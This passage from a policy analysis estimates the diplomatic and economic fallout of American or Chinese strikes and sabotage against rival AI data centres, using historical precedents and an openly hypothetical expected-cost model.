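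China can also choose whom to supply. Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy, reports that the United States received no yttrium after the leaders met in South Korea, and that its magnet imports stayed 9 per cent below normal. Shipments to the European Union returned to normal or set records. The group sees this as punishment for Washington's trade war and perhaps a reward for European restraint. China has not said so, and changes in demand may explain part of the difference in magnets. Governments deciding how to respond to a strike would still notice the pattern.

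### An open American strike on sites in China

Russia and most developing countries would probably condemn an American strike on training sites in China, and the United States would veto any Security Council resolution against it. In April 1986 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution condemning the American bombing of Libya. The General Assembly condemned the raid that November by 79 votes to 28, with 33 abstentions. In December 1989 it deplored the American invasion of Panama by 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. A strike on China would probably bring a larger majority, because China trades with nearly everyone, though many American allies would abstain.

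Few countries other than China would impose sanctions on the United States. None did over Iraq in 2003 or over either attack on Iran, and most governments did not respond to the 2025 US tariffs with their own. Russia might add sanctions, but it already trades little with the United States.

China's own reaction would cause most of the economic damage. The closest precedent for an American attack on Chinese property is the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called it a mistake, apologised and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights, but in November the two governments signed a trade agreement that brought China most of the way into the WTO. In 1999 China wanted American goodwill and had little it could withhold in retaliation. It can now withhold rare earths,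 and the United States could not credibly call an attack on several training sites an accident.

Countries such as India, Indonesia and the Gulf states would probably criticise the strike and keep trading with both sides, as most of them did after Russia invaded Ukraine. Beijing could encourage this by continuing to supply rare earths to governments that stayed out of the dispute. It might offer the Netherlands and Japan secure supplies if they relaxed their export controls on chipmaking machines. If either accepted, the strike would have weakened the policy that has slowed Chinese AI most.

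American allies would probably give limited military help. Japan and South Korea could expect Chinese missile strikes if the raid used their territory. Britain refused to let American forces use its bases for the first attacks on Iran in 2026 and allowed only "defensive" strikes afterwards. On that precedent, some allies would help shoot down Chinese missiles and a few might share intelligence, but hardly any would send aircraft to attack the data centres.

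### An open Chinese strike on sites in the United States

A Chinese strike on data centres in Virginia or Texas would fall under NATO's founding treaty, which treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. The allies have invoked that clause once, the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They sent radar aircraft to help patrol American skies, and most later sent troops to Afghanistan. The treaty lets each ally choose what to contribute, so a government afraid of war with China could offer sanctions instead of troops.

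Condemnation of a Chinese strike would be nearly as wide as in March 2022, when 141 countries demanded that Russia leave Ukraine. American diplomats would embarrass Beijing by quoting the state-run Global Times, which has likened armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

The Western response to Russia in 2022 is the best precedent for sanctions. The United States would probably freeze whatever Chinese reserves it could reach and threaten foreign banks that dealt with China, so some companies in neutral countries would obey American sanctions that their governments had refused to join. Europe and Japan would probably join, but more slowly than they did against Russia, because they buy far more from China than they ever bought from Russia and their factories would run short of magnets. They might well exempt essential Chinese goods for a year or two, as Europe did with Russian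 gas.

Allies might not be as united as they were in 2001. The United States has since put tariffs on most of them, threatened Spain with trade sanctions over its bases, and in late November 2026 announced plans for more tariffs on its major trading partners. If Washington had also refused international limits on AI, some governments might think China had a real fear, even if they rejected its response. An attack on American soil would probably outweigh these grievances at first, but they could weaken the coalition later.

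Few countries would help China. Russia might supply fuel and vote with it in the Security Council, partly in return for China buying Russian oil throughout the war in Ukraine. North Korea sent troops to fight for Russia in 2024, but its treaty with China requires help only if one of them is attacked. Brazil and much of Africa would probably condemn the strike but keep trading with China.

China would therefore almost certainly face higher international costs than the United States for the same act, but Chinese leaders who thought they were about to lose the race might accept them. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state falling behind might gladly lose some of its own AI facilities if it could destroy more valuable American ones. Retaliation in kind would not deter such a state, so he thinks the threatened punishment would have to go beyond its AI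 sector. Lasting sanctions are one such punishment.

### A strike on a site in a third country

Either power's target might be a data centre in a third country, such as the American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi. The reaction to a strike there would depend a good deal on how much the host country mattered to other countries.

In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which Washington linked to Osama bin Laden and to nerve gas. Outside experts soon doubted the evidence. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request and the Council sent nobody. Sudan was poor, isolated and already under American sanctions, and no country punished the United States for the strike.

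Qatar fared much better. In September 2025 Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas leaders were meeting, killing a Qatari security officer and several Hamas members. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East and was mediating in the Gaza war. Within two days all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, agreed on a statement that condemned the strike without naming Israel. Later that month Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu apologised to Qatar. President Trump then signed an order promising to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. But no government imposed sanctions on Israel over the raid.

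If China struck an American company's site in the Emirates, the Gulf states would probably condemn it and ask Washington for protection. They did so when Iran hit them in 2026, and the Security Council condemned Iran. But China buys a lot of Gulf oil, so they might stop short of sanctions. The United States has no mutual defence treaty with the Emirates, but it could hardly ignore the loss of one of its most advanced AI sites. A Chinese strike on a site in Britain or Norway would bring in NATO.

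An American strike on a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would antagonise a region that Washington is trying to win over. Malaysia and its neighbours would condemn it, and Muslim governments elsewhere might join them, as they did after the strike on Doha. Treaty allies such as the Philippines would probably say as little as possible. Malaysia could retaliate through its large chip-packaging industry, which serves American companies, but that could put its own large exports to the United States at risk.

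The target's owner would also respond. China might treat the loss of a site in Malaysia as an attack on itself, though it would find it easier to hold back than after an attack on Chinese soil. Washington might therefore see a strike abroad as less likely to escalate, but the strike would start a quarrel with a country that had no part in the AI race.

Hosting training clusters could draw more countries into a dispute on the American side. Brookings warns that if hard-to-replace clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States might take on new commitments to defend them, and host governments would gain leverage over Washington. But an attack might convince potential hosts that hosting is too dangerous, which would benefit the striker.

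### Sabotage traced a year later

Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because few states could mount the attack and American sensors would detect it. Sabotage is easier to hide, but he adds that attacks subtle enough to conceal may achieve less.

Suppose a training project fails, its owner blames faulty software, and investigators trace the damage to a foreign intelligence service a year later. If nobody died, the reaction abroad would probably be mild. If the United States was responsible, the main precedent would be Stuxnet. China and Russia would condemn the sabotage, and American allies would decline to comment, since most would have no losses. China might also exclude more American companies from its market. In 2023, during the dispute over chip exports, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company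 Micron.

If China was responsible, the United States and its allies would probably accuse it together. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for breaking into Microsoft email servers around the world, and the EU and NATO issued more cautious statements, but none of them imposed sanctions. An operation that wrecked something valuable might lead to measures against particular agencies and officers, as Russia's NotPetya attack did. Neutral governments would have little reason to act in either case.

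A saboteur's leverage over its victim matters, as do the saboteur's allies. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. France admitted responsibility two months later. New Zealand's Western allies hardly criticised France, and France could obstruct New Zealand's butter exports to Europe. The following year both governments asked the UN Secretary-General to settle the matter, and he ruled that France must apologise, pay $7 million and stop opposing those exports.

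The year's delay would help the saboteur in some ways. Public anger might be weaker, and other governments might already depend on the saboteur's AI. But if the victim had since built its system without disaster, the sabotage would look harder to justify. The saboteur would also have spent the year denying its role. If Washington and Beijing had held AI safety talks in that time, the victim would have good reason to doubt everything the saboteur had said in them.

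### The expected cost of an American strike

Open strikes carry the largest sums, so the American strike on sites in China is the best one to work through. Every input below is invented. Costs are in percentages of American GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 1 per cent is about $300 billion. Suppose that:

- China restricts trade with a probability of 90 per cent, costing the United States 1 per cent of GDP.
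- Third countries reject the American claim with a probability of 80 per cent, and their penalties and lost cooperation then cost 0.5 per cent.
- The dispute spreads to Taiwan and causes a chip crisis with a probability of 5 per cent, costing 10 per cent.
- The raid fails with a probability of 40 per cent, and a second raid adds 0.5 per cent.

The expected cost is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 2% of GDP, or about $600 billion

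The next table shows how the results change when one input at a time is halved or doubled. Deaths affect the estimate because third countries impose harsher penalties for a bloodier attack.

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of China's trade restrictions | 1% of GDP | 1.55% | 2.9% |
| Chance of a chip crisis | 5% | 1.75% | 2.5% |
| Severity of third countries' penalties (deaths) | 0.5% of GDP | 1.8% | 2.4% |
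| Chance that third countries reject the claim (belief) | 80% | 1.8% | 2.1%, at the maximum of 100% |
| Chance that the raid fails (success) | 40% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

China's trade restrictions affect the total most when every input changes by the same factor, but some inputs are much harder to estimate than others. China's rare-earth controls give some idea of what it could do, whereas there is no precedent for an attack on AI facilities leading to a crisis over Taiwan. An adviser could reasonably put the chance of such a crisis at 20 per cent instead of 5, which would raise the chip term from 0.5 to 2 per cent of GDP and the total to 3.5 per cent, or more than $1 trillion.

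Deaths, belief and success each move the American total by 0.4 points or less, because they mostly affect what third countries do, and third countries can do little to the United States. Suppose instead that China made the strike, that third countries' penalties would cost it 3 per cent of its GDP, and that the other inputs stayed the same. The 3 per cent is well below the 8.5 per cent of consumption that Baqaee and Malmberg expect sanctions to cost Russia in the long run, because China would be harder to isolate. China's total would be 4 per cent. Enough deaths to double the penalties would raise it to 6.4 per cent, a bigger increase than a 20 per cent chance of a chip crisis would cause. Halving the chance that other governments reject China's claim would cut the total to 2.8 per cent. China would therefore gain more than the United States from avoiding deaths and persuading other governments.

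Published estimates can anchor only some of these inputs. Bloomberg's estimate that a war over Taiwan would cost 10 per cent of world output suggests the scale of a chip crisis, though the American share of the loss could be smaller. Aquiar and colleagues' finding suggests that a few months of rare-earth controls would cost far less than 1 per cent of GDP, so the starting value assumes a long and broad embargo. Delaney's probabilities and the tabletop games that Abecassis describes cover whether the rivals would attack each other and whether the victim would stop, but not how Japan or India would respond. The exercise CNAS recommends would be more useful if some players represented those governments and decided on sanctions, bases and chip controls.

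### What the sum leaves out

Some losses can't sensibly be measured in money. After a raid, China would probably end the new talks on AI, and the two countries would lose their channel for reporting a dangerous system just when each had most reason to fear the other. Foreign scientists might stop working with American laboratories. Other states might also copy the justification. If the United States could justify bombing a data centre by what its AI might become, India or Pakistan could use the same argument against the other's laboratories, and China could use it against American ones.

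The sum also treats its inputs as unrelated, although one event could make several of them worse. A raid that killed hundreds of engineers would harden China's response, make third countries less willing to believe the American case, and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely. Suppose that four inputs each had a one-in-four chance of turning out badly. If they were unrelated, the chance of all four turning out badly would be one in 256. If a single cause such as mass deaths drove them all, it could be as high as one in four. The average cost might barely change, but the worst outcome would be much more likely than the sum implies.

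The sum counts military retaliation separately, so its largest omission is nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear exchange would cost the equivalent of 20 years of American output, not counting the value of the lives lost. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one would then add 2 per cent of GDP to the expected cost, doubling the original total. A one-in-a-hundred chance would add 20 per cent, ten times as much as everything else combined. No forecasting method can reliably tell these two probabilities apart.
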